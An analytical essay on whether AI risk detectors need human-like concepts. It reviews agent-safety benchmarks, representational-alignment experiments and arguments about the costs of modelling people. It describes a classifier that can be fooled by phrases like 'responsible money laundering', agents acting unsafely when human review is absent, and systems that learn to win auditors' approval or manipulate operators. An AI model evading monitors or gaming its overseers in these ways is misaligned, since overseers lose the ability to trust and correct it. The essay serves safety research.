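Some of the mistakes suggest that the probe relied partly on individual words. It classified a message about leaving through emergency exit doors to collect a food delivery as high-stakes, but not after the researchers removed the word "emergency". It could also misclassify requests promoting "responsible money laundering" as low-stakes. A person would not usually make either mistake, and someone could exploit the second to get a dangerous request past the probe.

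### When one detail changes the danger

Zhu's argument is mainly about unfamiliar cases, so the most relevant tests alter a situation and check whether the model detects the change. Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026), in *AURA-Eval*, started with 157 records of agents facing accidental risks. They changed one feature at a time, such as how many people an action affected or whether anyone could review it before it took effect. In each of the resulting 1,249 test items, a model had to write the next thought and action from the moment of decision.

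The study covered 20 models. When there was a safe way to do what the user asked, the most advanced models acted unsafely 5–7% of the time. When there was none, and the model had to stop, ask or suggest something else, they acted unsafely 27–40% of the time. Removing human review had a particularly large effect. Without it, models acted unsafely in 45 of the 86 cases where they had acted safely in the original situation.

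In one example, models refused to send customers' personal data outside the company without a further check, but sent it once the user had approved the sharing in advance and become unavailable. The data were just as sensitive as before. But some people might think the approval settled the matter, so a few of these failures may be disagreements about what permission covers.

A model can recognise a danger and still act unsafely. Llama 3.1 8B did so about half the time, even after describing the harm that would follow. But unsafe actions most commonly came from overlooking the risk and then carrying out the request, which is the failure Zhu feared.

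Shang and colleagues scored their results with a panel of language models, and compared similar panels with people. Human annotators agreed with each other on 89% of judgements about whether an action was safe. A panel of five models agreed with the human verdict on 79% of judgements overall, and on 97% of those where all five models gave the same answer. A developer could therefore send an action to a person whenever the models disagree.

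An earlier study helps explain why models overlook dangers that they seem to understand. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, gave nine models three versions of the same 328 dangerous situations:

| What the model had to do | Share of cases it passed |
|---|---|
| Say whether a short, general description was risky | Over 98% |
| Say whether a detailed record of an agent's actions was risky | 60–88% |
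| Continue the task without doing anything risky | 5–26% |

The first two rows may overstate the models' ability, because every case was risky and a model that always answered "yes" would have passed them all. Even so, the drop between the rows shows that models often failed to recognise a danger in a detailed record when they had recognised it in general terms. For example, the danger is obvious in "The agent deleted files without checking whether they mattered", but harder to spot in a list of commands and file names.

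Tang and colleagues used this finding to build a safety check. One model turned the agent's proposed action into a general description, and a second examined that description for risks. GPT-4o originally passed the third test 9% of the time. It passed 54% of the time when instructed to be careful and 72% of the time with the check. The models therefore already had much of the necessary knowledge, but describing the situation in the terms people use to talk about danger helped.

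Models sometimes have difficulty with those terms. *EMBGuard* (2026) used GPT-4o to judge whether two descriptions of a household hazard referred to the same danger. GPT-4o usually agreed with people. But when one description had a tea towel across a microwave door and the other had a sponge inside the door, GPT-4o focused on the objects and treated them as different hazards, while people focused on what could go wrong and saw both as something blocking the door. This is a small example of the difference in categories that Zhu's fourth step is about.

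### Whether the system has to be smarter than people

In his sixth step, Zhu claims that if a system's "brain" starts out very different from its principal's, it cannot model the principal's representations unless it is significantly smarter. A language model starts as a large set of random numbers and learns by predicting text, so it starts out very different from a human brain. Yet Qwen2.5-32B, a fairly small model from 2024 that few people would call significantly smarter than a person, matched the human labels on 96% of the R-Judge records when Luo and colleagues gave it similar examples.

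The model learned from an enormous amount of human writing, and a defender of step 6 could raise this as an objection. But step 6 is about where a system starts, and learning from that writing is what moved the model closer to human categories.

The objection is stronger for the systems Zhu and Christiano were discussing. A participant in the 2018 thread observed that the early agents in Christiano's plan would lack human common sense and any understanding of natural language. An AI like that would have to learn to understand people from much less evidence, and the results for language models do not show that it could.

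Predicting people's verdicts is also different from sharing their representations. The probes provide some evidence about the model's representations, since a simple classifier could find something resembling "high stakes" in a single layer. But the mistake about emergency exits shows that this internal feature differs from the human category. Step 6 therefore looks wrong as a general rule about predicting people's judgements, and doubtful as a rule about learning their categories.

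Greater intelligence would not obviously fix the remaining errors either. Tang and colleagues found that more capable models had only a slightly smaller gap between recognising a risk in general and recognising it in a detailed record. The gap between recognising a risk and avoiding it was almost unrelated to capability. In Li and colleagues' tests, specialised training cut a small model's miss rate from 94% to 11%, slightly below GPT-5.4's, but with many more false alarms. This fits Christiano's expectation that skill at modelling people would depend largely on how developers used a model's capacity.

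Zhu's remaining worry is that such predictors fail in unfamiliar cases. The 2025 and 2026 tests partly support this, because accuracy fell when the records were longer or a detail changed the danger. But the models did not fail completely, and nobody has shown that a lack of human representations caused the errors. A limited ability to keep track of long records could produce the same results.

### When people misjudge the danger

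Zhu conceded that even a perfect predictor of a principal's judgement would have the same blind spots as the principal. He thought that people are bad at anticipating rare, extreme events, and briefly gave the example of "daemons", unwanted agents that might arise inside a very large automated search for solutions to a problem. Most people would see such a search as a harmless calculation, so a system that had learned from them would not flag it.

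*Safe RL + Human Intervention* defines a catastrophe as an action that a human overseer considers unacceptable under any circumstances. This definition is practical because developers know whose judgments to collect. But it also means that the overseer can't be wrong about what is catastrophic, so a system can have a perfect record while doing harm that the overseer doesn't recognise.

People are more likely to misjudge danger when a technology is new to them or when a tiny harm affects a very large number of people. If an agent raised a fee by a few pence for ten million customers, each charge would look trivial even though the total would be large. Shang and colleagues found that models acted unsafely especially often when the researchers changed the number of people or things affected. The models may not have learned this weakness from people, but training on human labels is unlikely to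 correct a mistake that the labellers share.

One reply is that a human assistant would have the same blind spots. Christiano pointed out that perfect safety would require a perfect understanding of physics and of every relevant moral fact, which no assistant has. The comparison is fair if the AI does roughly what a person would have done, but less fair if it works much faster or uses methods no person has tried, because human intuitions about danger developed without experience of such speed or methods. An AI's mistakes may also spread further, because a thousand agents using the same predictor would all miss the same danger, whereas a thousand human assistants would have somewhat different blind spots and one of them might raise the alarm.

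Developers can also combine the predictor with checks that do not depend on opinion. Christiano's rule about resources would flag a very large search because it uses a great deal of computing power, even if everyone thought it was harmless. Adding checks can also cause more interruptions. If two checks each flag 5% of harmless actions, using both could flag up to 10%. The principal might also approve the search anyway, because they still think it is harmless.

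### Predicting what people would think on reflection

A more ambitious reply is to predict a person's considered judgement, which is what they would think if they knew the relevant facts and had time to reflect. Christiano used this standard when he described a binding agreement that people "would eventually recognize as suboptimal". For example, a business owner might let an agent merge two records that look like duplicates, but would object on learning that they belong to a father and son, so a system that predicted the owner's considered judgement would flag the merge.

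Developers can approximate this by giving annotators more time and more information about an action's consequences. They can also ask people to judge past decisions again once the results are known. But hindsight can mislead, as the comment on Christiano's post suggests, because a bad outcome does not prove that the agent could have foreseen it. A system trained on such labels might learn to classify ordinary actions as dangerous because they happened to end badly.

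The most important cases may have no labels. Nobody has spent years reflecting on whether certain simulated minds can suffer and then reported a settled answer, so a predictor would have to extend what it learned from easier questions, and nobody could check the result. Reflection also may not lead to a single answer, since the same person might reach different conclusions depending on which arguments they heard first.

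In *Learning with catastrophes*, Christiano accepts that a powerful AI could do something catastrophic that looks inoffensive to a human oracle judging its actions. His own proposal is to make the oracle a team of people and AIs that is more competent than the system in training. The team must also be able to find out what information that system has about its own actions. Christiano calls this the informed oversight problem and does not claim to have solved it.

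Zhu expected the tacit part of the principal's judgement to become significantly distorted if it passed through a team of many well-meaning assistants who did not think like the principal. The team might know far more than the principal about a plan's consequences and still misjudge which consequences the principal would mind. Such errors are difficult to test for, because the team is used for cases that the principal cannot judge alone.

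Acting on a judgement that the principal has not yet made can also be dangerous. Christiano gave the example of an AI that works from an indirect definition of his long-term values. He thought that even if it was right about those values, it would probably take power from him in the short term to pursue them more effectively, so it would be aligned in his sense but not corrigible.

A system that only flags actions can avoid this danger by using its prediction of the principal's considered judgement to add warnings, never to remove them. It would flag an action if it predicted that the principal would be concerned either now or after reflection, so a wrong prediction about reflection would at worst lead to a needless warning. But a warning alone will not help a principal who sees nothing wrong with the action. The system also has to explain why the action is dangerous, and the principal has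 to decide whether to believe an explanation they may not be able to check.

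## Training systems to represent the world as people do

A system can predict people's verdicts without changing its own categories. If Zhu is right in the fourth step that robust generalisation requires the principal's representations, developers should try to change those categories. Since 2023, researchers have tested whether systems with more human-like representations learn values faster and make fewer mistakes.

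Zhu's argument works only if human-like representations are necessary. An experiment in which more human-like systems do better shows that such representations help, but not that they are enough to make a system safe or that a very different system could not do equally well.

### Measuring similarity

Researchers usually compare representations through judgements of similarity. They ask people how alike the items in each pair are, get ratings of the same pairs from a model, and calculate how well the two sets agree. A common measure is the Spearman correlation, which looks only at the order of the pairs. If there are *n* pairs without ties, and *d* is the difference between a pair's two ranks, then

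ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

A score of 1 means the person and the model put the pairs in the same order, and a score of 0 means the two orders are unrelated.

A hypothetical agent at a car rental firm judges actions mostly by the wording of the command. The table gives ratings from 0 to 100.

| Pair of actions | Person | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Wipe the live data / cancel every reservation | 90 | 20 |
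| Wipe the live data / wipe an empty test volume | 30 | 95 |
| Wipe an empty test volume / cancel a lunch order | 25 | 5 |
| Cancel every reservation / cancel a lunch order | 20 | 90 |
| Cancel every reservation / wipe an empty test volume | 10 | 15 |
| Wipe the live data / cancel a lunch order | 5 | 10 |

The squared differences in rank add up to 20, so ρ is about 0.43. The agent gets this middling score even though it barely distinguishes destroying the firm's data from clearing an empty volume.

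The score also depends on which part of a network researchers examine. *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?* (2026) reports that the layer that best matched people was the last one in every convolutional network tested, but a middle one in vision transformers trained on images with text. *MAME* (2026) describes a model whose higher-level visual features matched people's while its low-level processing did not. A single number for how human-like a model is can therefore be misleading.

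### Learning moral judgements from similar actions

In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) tested whether an agent with more human-like representations does less harm while learning what people value. They wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as refusing to pay for a taxi ride or collecting a raffle prize. People rated how ethical each action was, from 0 to 100, and rated the similarity of all 1,225 possible pairs of actions.

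The agent then faced a *multi-armed bandit*, a problem in which it repeatedly chooses among options and learns only the reward of the one it picks. In each of 1,000 rounds, it saw ten actions, chose one, and received a reward close to people's rating of that action. This phase used 25 of the 50 actions. In a second phase, the agent chose among the other 25 without feedback.

Each agent had a fixed table of similarities, which it used to extend what it had learned. If it lost points for stealing sweets, it lowered its estimate for every action the table listed as similar. In a simplified case, the agent knows the scores y₁ and y₂ of two actions, and its estimate for a new one is

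ŷ = c(y₁ + y₂) / (1 + k)

Here *c* is the new action's similarity to each known action, and *k* is the similarity of the known actions to each other. Suppose both known actions score −3 on a scale from −3 to 3, and *k* is 0. If *c* is 0.5, the agent also gives the new action −3. If *c* is 0.1 in the agent's table, the estimate is −0.6, and the agent treats a terrible action as only slightly bad.

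The researchers counted any choice that people rated below 50 as harmful. An agent using people's own similarity ratings made about 38 harmful choices in the first phase and 18 in the second. An agent that judged similarity only by the length of the descriptions made 594 and 438. This difference is unsurprising because length is irrelevant to ethics. When the reward in the first phase depended on length instead of ethics, the length-based agent did better.

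The comparison among 20 tables taken from language models is more informative. Their correlations with people's ratings ranged from 0.06 to 0.40. Agents with more human-like tables made slightly more harmful choices in the first phase but fewer in the second (correlation −0.69). Wynn and colleagues found that the extra harmful choices in the first phase were mostly rated just below the cut-off of 50, and that these agents made far fewer severely harmful ones. Counting harmful choices gives an action rated 49 the same weight as one rated 2, so the count can be a poor guide to safety.

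The experiment covered nine other values, including honesty and fairness, with mostly similar results. The exception was judging how difficult an action is, where a more human-like table gave no significant advantage on new actions. The researchers suspected that difficulty depends too much on the individual for a shared representation to help.

Human-like representations helped, but another experiment in the same paper is evidence that they aren't necessary. Wynn and colleagues had nine language models choose actions directly, after reading a list of earlier choices and rewards. Even the worst averaged fewer than three harmful choices, and most averaged less than one. Two of them, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, correlated only 0.40 and 0.36 with people's similarity ratings.

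That evidence has two weaknesses. The researchers asked people how *similar* two actions were but asked the GPT models how *related* they were, so the scores may understate how human-like the models are. The language models' training data also included a great deal of text about theft and fairness, an advantage that the early agents in Christiano's plan would lack.

Wynn and colleagues cite another paper by Sucholutsky and Griffiths, *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning* (2023), as showing that models with human-like representations often learn better from few examples and cope better with attacks and distributional shift. This supports the claim that such representations help, though "often" leaves room for exceptions. If models with very un-human representations also learned well from few examples, human-like representations could not be necessary for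 that kind of learning.

An agent can learn values without a table of similarities, using a standard method that treats every action separately. In more than 2,300 simulated runs, Wynn and colleagues scrambled the table to different degrees and found that, past a certain amount of scrambling, an agent using it did worse than the standard method. But the standard method is unsuitable for grave risks, because the agent discovers that an action is harmful by taking it.

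### Making image models more human-like

Wynn and colleagues kept each agent's representations fixed. In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (*Nature*, 2025), Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues instead changed the representations of models that recognise images. These models usually distinguish closely related categories well, such as two breeds of dog, but they represent broader relationships less systematically. One model placed lizards close to some plants and fruit because the pictures had similar textures, colours or backgrounds.

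The training started from an existing set of human judgements about 1,854 objects. People had looked at three pictures at a time and picked the odd one out, which implies that they found the other two most alike. A model's version of this choice comes from its similarity scores, S. Leaving out a scaling constant, the probability that it considers pictures *i* and *j* the closest pair is

exp(Sᵢⱼ) / [exp(Sᵢⱼ) + exp(Sᵢₖ) + exp(Sⱼₖ)]

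If the three scores are 2, 0 and 0, the model chooses *k* as the odd one out with a probability of about 79%.

Muttenthaler and colleagues used this formula in three steps:

1. They adjusted the representations of a large image model, the "teacher", until its probabilities matched people's choices, including how uncertain people were.
2. They had the teacher judge a huge number of new picture triplets, because collecting that many judgements from people would have been too expensive.
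3. They trained other models, the "students", to reproduce the teacher's probabilities, with a penalty for moving too far from their original settings.

To test the students, the researchers collected new odd-one-out judgements from 473 people. The table shows how often the models' choices matched the majority's. Guessing would give 33%.

| Pictures compared | Models before training | Models after training | One person compared with the others |
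|---|---|---|---|
| From very different categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| From the same category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |

On the broad comparisons, the trained models predicted the majority's choice better than a typical person did. Their uncertainty also became more like people's, as they were less certain about triplets that took people longer to judge. This could help an agent decide when to ask for help, although the researchers did not test that. Two general-purpose models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did about as well as the better image models had done before this training, so learning from language had not produced the structure that the training did.

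The training also improved performance on other tasks. When the models had to learn new categories from one labelled picture each, 32 of 40 results improved. All the models did better under distributional shift and on photographs that tend to fool machines but not people, where accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. Making the representations more human-like therefore improved performance in the kind of case Zhu worried about.

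But the improved systems still make mistakes, so the improvements don't show that human-like representations are enough. They also don't show that such representations are necessary, because some other kind of training might improve robustness equally well. Muttenthaler and colleagues describe their gains as comparable to those of the best methods designed specifically for robustness.

The students may also have improved partly because they were copying a large and capable teacher. In one study, every participant agreed more often with the aligned model than with an unaligned comparison model when the two disagreed. That confirms that training made the models more human-like, but it doesn't show how much of the added robustness came from the human judgements.

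Google DeepMind (2025), which employs several of the researchers, described the project as a step towards more trustworthy AI. The paper is more cautious about copying people, noting that human judgements contain flaws and contradictions and that representations may differ between individuals and cultures. Its models also do not account for context. For example, scissors belong with pens on a desk but with knives at an airport security check. An agent that flags dangerous actions would often have to adjust for context in this way.

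### Inferring values from what people do

An agent may have to learn what its principal values by watching what they do. Researchers call this *inverse reinforcement learning*, because an observer works backwards from the behaviour to the reward. If ζ is the sequence of situations and actions the observer sees, and R is a possible reward, then

P(R | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R) × P(R)

The observer favours rewards that would make the person's behaviour likely. To calculate that likelihood, it normally assumes that the person knows how the world works, including which routes are open.

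*Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) shows how this assumption can fail. Alice prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant, but the bakery is in a courtyard that she can reach only by walking through an unlocked building. She doesn't realise she can do this, so she gets her coffee at the restaurant. An observer that assumes she knows about this route wrongly concludes that she prefers the restaurant.

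Their remedy is to infer two things together, the reward and the person's *construal*, which is the simplified picture of the world they are planning with. If T̃ stands for the construal, the observer calculates

P(R, T̃ | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R, T̃) × P(R, T̃)

Suppose someone watches Alice make three trips in different parts of town. On the first, the bakery and the restaurant are both easy to reach, and she goes to the bakery. On the other two, the bakery is in a courtyard, and she goes to the restaurant. Assume that 95% of the time she makes the best choice she knows of, and that all four explanations below are equally likely at the start.

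| Explanation | Probability of the three trips |
|---|---|
| Prefers the bakery, knows about the passages | 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.002 |
| Prefers the bakery, doesn't know | 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.857 |
| Prefers fast food, knows about the passages | 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.045 |
| Prefers fast food, doesn't know | 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.045 |

The standard method uses only the explanations in which Alice knows about the passages, and gives a 5% chance that she prefers the bakery. The joint method uses all four explanations and gives a chance of about 90%.

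Rane and colleagues also derived a limit on how much worse an observer can perform if it ignores construals:

γ × |R|max / (1 − γ)² × D

Here |R|max is the largest possible reward or penalty, D is the largest difference between the real world and the person's picture of it, and γ sets how much future rewards count. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 increases the factor γ/(1 − γ)² from 90 to 9,900. Misunderstanding what someone knows can therefore cause a large loss when the stakes are high or the consequences last a long time, though this is the worst case and the actual loss may be much smaller.

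In simulated mazes built like the courtyard example, the standard method confidently inferred the wrong preference and the joint method inferred the right one. The researchers then showed four sets of paths to 100 people. In the difficult case, 70% identified the person's real preference, and at least 98% did so in each of the others. People's answers correlated at 0.97 with the joint method's and at 0.76 with the standard method's, but each correlation is based on only four scenarios. The instructions had also told participants that someone might not notice the passages, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether people would have considered that possibility without being told.

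Rane and colleagues conclude that without concept alignment, value alignment may often be impossible. They make a good case that an observer learning from behaviour needs to know how the person sees the situation. But the observer doesn't have to see it that way itself. In the example, it knows more about the buildings than Alice does, and if it adopted her view of the town, it would no longer know about the passage. The observer needs a model of the person, which is less than Zhu's fourth step requires.

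Zhu could reply that the researchers told the joint method which feature Alice might have missed. They acknowledge that real situations have countless features and that their simple model would not be enough. An AI with no concept of a distinction could not consider whether a person was making it. An AI might therefore need to know the range of concepts that people use, even if it doesn't need to share any one person's concepts.

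An agent that can talk to its principal doesn't have to infer everything from behaviour. *Alignment Games* (Subramonyam, Agrawala and Follmer, 2025) gives the example of a request to make a poster more appealing to a five-year-old. The designer adds cartoons, but the client wanted bold shapes and less text. In the paper's framework, the system shows which features it is considering and what it is aiming for, and the user corrects that interpretation before asking for another poster. The framework doesn't assume that the AI has human-like concepts, and it requires the user and the system to agree only as much as the task needs.

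An agent asked to delete old accounts could use the same approach. It might say that it takes "old" to mean unused for a year, and the owner could reply that accounts with stored files don't count. This would prevent some mistakes without changing the agent's representations, but it would not help with a distinction that neither of them mentioned. Subramonyam and colleagues support their framework with examples but give no evidence that it prevents harm.

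### The case for reasoning like the user

Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) make a different case for human-like systems in *Position*, a paper presented at the machine learning conference ICML. They argue that many people want an AI that reasons as they would with enough time and information and truthfully explains its reasoning. They think this matters most when stakes are high, and that some people and governments may not trust any other kind of AI to act for them.

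The researchers surveyed 150 people in the United States and excluded eight who had finished unusually quickly or slowly. They described three kinds of AI: one that could not explain its decisions, one that explained an unfamiliar way of reasoning, and one that explained reasoning like that of a thoughtful, informed person. They told participants to assume all three were equally accurate. About 87% of participants could imagine situations where they would prefer the human-like one.

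A statistically significant majority of participants preferred the human-like AI for five of 16 specific uses, including moral advice, medical allocation, bail and military targeting. Participants tended to prefer the AI with unfamiliar reasoning for troubleshooting software, analysing investment risk and flagging credit card fraud. Those uses are closer to detecting dangerous actions, so the survey supports human-like risk detection less than its overall result suggests.

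Participants also rated how much various qualities would affect their trust, on a scale from 0 to 5. High stakes raised the rating for deciding as the user would want by 0.37 points, for accuracy by 0.65, for correcting systematic errors by 0.76, and for clear explanations by 0.80. People seem to want similar reasoning more when the stakes are high, but the increase was smaller than for the other qualities. The wording may also have favoured the human-like AI, since "thoughtful" and "informed" sound more attractive than "unfamiliar or foreign".

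Survey participants were told to treat the systems as equally accurate, so the survey can't show that human-like reasoning detects more dangers. Keswani and colleagues suggest that human-like reasoning could still improve safety, because users who understand why a system made a decision may be better able to predict where it will fail. This is plausible when a person reviews the system's warnings. But the paper also cites work in which AI systems that approached a problem differently from people caught errors that people missed, and a system that reasons exactly like its user would lose that advantage.

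The paper also reports that similarity may matter much more in some respects than in others. Military medics were willing to delegate triage decisions to colleagues who accepted somewhat more or less personal risk than they did, but medics who ignored group membership in their own decisions were often unwilling to delegate to someone who favoured patients from their own group. An AI system might likewise differ from its principal in many ways and still be acceptable, as long as it doesn't break a few firm rules.

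A system that reasons like a person need not be less accurate on narrow decisions. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2026) models how people choose which patient should receive a kidney, allowing for the simplifying rules they use. It reports that these models predicted people's choices at least as accurately as earlier ones. But choosing between two patients involves a short list of known features, and an agent with access to a company's servers has no such list for its decisions.

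### From laboratory tasks to severe risks

A high similarity score gives little assurance about rare dangers because it averages over many ordinary comparisons. Suppose an agent ranks all 1,225 pairs in Wynn and colleagues' experiment exactly as people do, except that it ranks the least similar pair as the most similar. Its correlation with the human ranking falls only from 1 to 0.995. If that pair consisted of a routine deletion and a disastrous one, the agent could score almost perfectly and still cause the disaster.

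The bandit experiments also let the agent learn from its mistakes. The actions in them were mostly minor wrongs, such as stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper, and 38 harmful choices in 1,000 rounds was a good result. An agent that could destroy a company's records would have to recognise the danger before it first acted. The second phase is closer to this because the agent got no feedback, but even the agent that used people's own similarity ratings made 18 harmful choices.

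Image models face unfamiliar cases too, but the researchers score mistaking one flower for another the same as missing something dangerous. Average accuracy could therefore improve while the most serious errors remain. The method could also remove those errors, since a model that groups things by what they are rather than how they look should be harder to mislead with superficial changes. These results give developers a reason to try the method on dangerous actions, but not to assume it will work.

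They could do this by asking people for odd-one-out judgements about actions instead of photographs. Given a choice between deleting live data, deleting an empty test volume and cancelling every reservation, most people would probably pick the test volume as the odd one out. Training on enough such examples might teach an agent to group actions by their consequences instead of their commands. But someone has to include the right comparisons. If nobody thought to compare a harmless simulation with one whose simulated minds might suffer, the agent would have to extend the human pattern to that case without help.

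## What modelling people costs

An agent that can predict its principal's objections could use that knowledge to avoid harm, or to get a harmful plan approved. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant advise caution about building advanced AI on human models. They do not consider their arguments decisive, but offer them as reasons to work on alternatives such as impact measures.

### Audits that depend on human judgement

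Suppose a city asks an AI to design its public transport. The developers run the system on data from invented cities, then on stranger ones to test it under distributional shift. The designs look sensible, and the system supports them with figures and arguments. The developers have to decide whether to trust it with the real city.

Kumar and Garrabrant think that how much to trust experts' approval of a design should depend on whether the system that produced it models people. If the system models only transport, a design that impresses experts is probably a good one. If it also models what experts approve of, the design may be good or may just be suited to pleasing them. The experts can't easily tell which, because their approval is the test.

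Suppose, for illustration, that a system considers 100 designs, 20 of them good, and experts would approve all 20. If the system knows nothing about the experts, they might overlook the flaws in eight of the 80 bad designs and so approve 28 designs, 71% of them good. If the system knows how to present flaws so that experts overlook them, and does so for 60 of the bad designs, the experts would approve 80 designs, only 25% of them good.

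Leaving out the human model does not make the audit fully independent. If developers reject a strange design, adjust the system and try again, they may stop at a version whose flaws they cannot see. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this to be a smaller problem than when the system models its auditors, because it arises only when someone runs an audit, while a system that models its auditors can take their likely reaction into account for every design it considers.

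Requests for approval have the same weakness. If training rewards an agent whenever its principal says yes, the agent may learn to describe deleting customer records as routine maintenance. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because the training rewards whatever wording gets approval.

There is some evidence that learned models of human preference differ from the preferences themselves. Developers often train a *reward model* to predict which of two answers people would prefer, and then train a language model to score well on it. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that superficial features of answers correlated at +0.36 with reward models' choices but at −0.12 with people's choices. A language model trained to score well on such a reward model could learn to add features that people slightly dislike.

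Human auditors have a good chance of noticing that kind of error, because their preferences are the opposite. They are much less likely to notice a feature that misleads both them and the reward model, and comparing the model's choices with theirs would not reveal it.

### Bugs, manipulation and threats

Kumar and Garrabrant also argue that programming errors are more dangerous in a system that models what people care about. Their simplest example is a reversed sign, which makes a system pursue the opposite of its goal. The error would probably make a puzzle-solving system useless, but a system meant to satisfy people may pursue what they hate.

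*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports a training run in which a language model was rewarded according to a measure learned from people's ratings and penalized for straying too far from natural language. A bug reversed the sign of the reward. That alone would usually have produced incoherent text, but the bug also reversed the sign of the penalty, and the model kept writing fluently while being trained towards low ratings. Raters had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished.

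Bad data can have a similar effect. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), researchers trained a leading reward model on 1,000 pairs of answers from one subject area, with labels that favoured harm. This also inverted the model's preferences in seven other areas. The same data had a less complete effect on the language model that the reward model was built from. The researchers chose harmful data, so the result does not show how often ordinary mistakes would do this. But if a developer used a reward model to flag dangerous actions, one bad batch of labels might make it miss unrelated dangers.

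A system that understands people could also manipulate them. Kumar and Garrabrant point out that a good psychological model would help an AI guess which security loopholes its operators might overlook and how they would respond to its behaviour. They think that, among possible designs, a system that models people well is close to one that manipulates them.

A commenter on the essay thought this sounded like magical thinking. If a police analyst trains a simple model to predict which crimes will go unsolved, nobody would worry that it was close to a system for committing the perfect crime. This objection is good when the model only produces a number, but less convincing for an agent that chooses its own actions and writes its own messages. Garrabrant later explained that he meant someone inspecting a system's internal workings would struggle to tell whether it was modelling people or manipulating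 them, not that it would spontaneously switch from the first to the second.

Finally, people could extort an AI that cares about its principal's values by threatening to harm whatever it is protecting. Another commenter replied that any agent with goals has this problem, even if it has no bugs. The risk is small for a system that only flags actions, because it cannot make concessions.

### Minds that might matter morally

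To predict how someone would react to a disaster, a very powerful AI might simulate that person in such detail that the simulation suffers. Its safety check would then cause the mindcrime that Christiano thought a well-meaning AI might overlook. This concern applies to models much more detailed than the small classifiers that now detect high-stakes conversations. Kumar and Garrabrant add that predicting people, who have goals, makes a system slightly more likely to develop parts with goals of their own.

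The AI itself might also deserve moral consideration. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine a company that builds Emma, a computer emulation of a human brain. The company tests whether she is safe by tricking her into believing she has escaped. When she makes a choice the company dislikes, it erases her memory, adjusts her and tests her again. Bradley and Saad list ten ways this process could wrong her, including deception, brainwashing and destroying copies of her.

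They argue that the company would have to justify this treatment even if there were only a 1% chance that Emma's interests mattered as much as a human's. One stage of her training lasts about 10 million years as she experiences it. At 1%, that is an expected 100,000 years of morally significant experience.

Making an AI less human-like would not remove the problem. Bradley and Saad describe *alien harms*, which are kinds of harm that people cannot undergo or even imagine. An AI with a strange mind might suffer in ways its developers would never think to check for. A more human-like mind makes alien harms less likely, but it also makes the AI more likely to deserve moral consideration and training more likely to wrong it in familiar ways.

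This trade-off matters most if Zhu was right to suspect that some tacit knowledge requires a human-like architecture. A developer who copied the brain to get that knowledge would have good reason to worry about the copy's welfare. Training an ordinary classifier to predict people's verdicts raises much less concern. Sharing a category with people, such as "our customers' bookings", is also no evidence that a system can suffer.

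### An AI that avoids modelling minds

Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* describes a design by Yudkowsky that would avoid many of these risks. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "genie" to mean an AI that carries out a series of limited tasks for its user. A behaviourist genie would not model any mind in more detail than a list of approved models allows, but it could still understand objects and technology extremely well. Its designers would hope that this limit prevents mindcrime, keeps the AI from manipulating its programmers, and makes it harder for the AI to improve itself.

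One version would detect when a problem was about to require a model of a mind, and would use an approved model instead. It would have to reliably recognise every such problem, including problems about things that people merely influence, such as a city's traffic, prices and demand for electricity. Another version would use only known algorithms, and people would approve each new subject before the AI modelled it. If the AI proposed one subject every second of the day and each took a minute to check, it would need 180 people working eight hours a day.

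The genie could recognise some dangers to people from physical facts. Its approved models might include where people are, how fast they walk and that they need air. It could then predict that a gas leak would kill everyone in a building, and a fixed rule could make it stop. But without a model of how readers would react to a false report of a missile attack, it could not predict that the report would start a war. It would also be poor at recognising a request that its user would later regret.

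A commenter on the Arbital page doubts that anyone would give up so much usefulness for safety, and adds that if an AI were safe only until it began thinking about people, something would already be deeply wrong with it. That is probably true, but developers may not know that their system has such a flaw, and keeping it ignorant of people could limit the damage until they find out. The genie would still require other safety work, since according to the page its designers would have to solve most of the corrigibility problem.

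### An AI confined to science and engineering

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, describes a related proposal called STEM AI in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). Developers would train a system only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. They would also use tools that reveal its internal workings to make sure it was not modelling anything else.

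Developers of an AI system that does not model human cognition would have to turn each danger to people into a technical requirement, such as a limit on a drug's toxicity to liver cells, because the system would not look for those dangers itself. It could check that limit using chemistry alone. It could not warn them that patients would take a second dose because the first worked slowly, or that a customer asking for a certain molecule wanted a poison. People would have to catch those dangers before using the system's results.

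Hubinger expects that the most capable STEM systems would tend to develop aims that conflict with people's, but he hopes this would be easier to prevent in a system without human models. A system that works only on science could still create another system that models people, so restricting the subject matter is not quite enough.

He also points out that STEM AI could not help people align other AIs, because its safety depends on not modelling people at all. It might produce technology that made advanced AI easier to build without making it any safer. Still, solving protein folding and similar problems could be valuable enough to justify building such a system.

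A more recent proposal also focuses on science but does not exclude human models. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a "Scientist AI" that only estimates probabilities and has no goals of its own. It is meant to separate whether a statement is true from whether someone would say it, since people can lie or be mistaken. This requires some understanding of people, so the design relies on removing the AI's goals rather than its knowledge of humans.

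### Why human models are hard to avoid

*Thoughts on Human Models* lists several difficulties with avoiding human models. Tasks that seem to have nothing to do with people can still reveal something about them. A transport system has to suit its passengers, and a collection of puzzles contains information about whoever designed it. People also tend to leave things they care about out of their instructions, and the obvious remedy, a system that works out what they meant, requires a human model. For some jobs, imitating human thought may be the best way to perform well. If an AI without human models solved a hard technical problem, people would still have to work out how to use the solution to make the world better.

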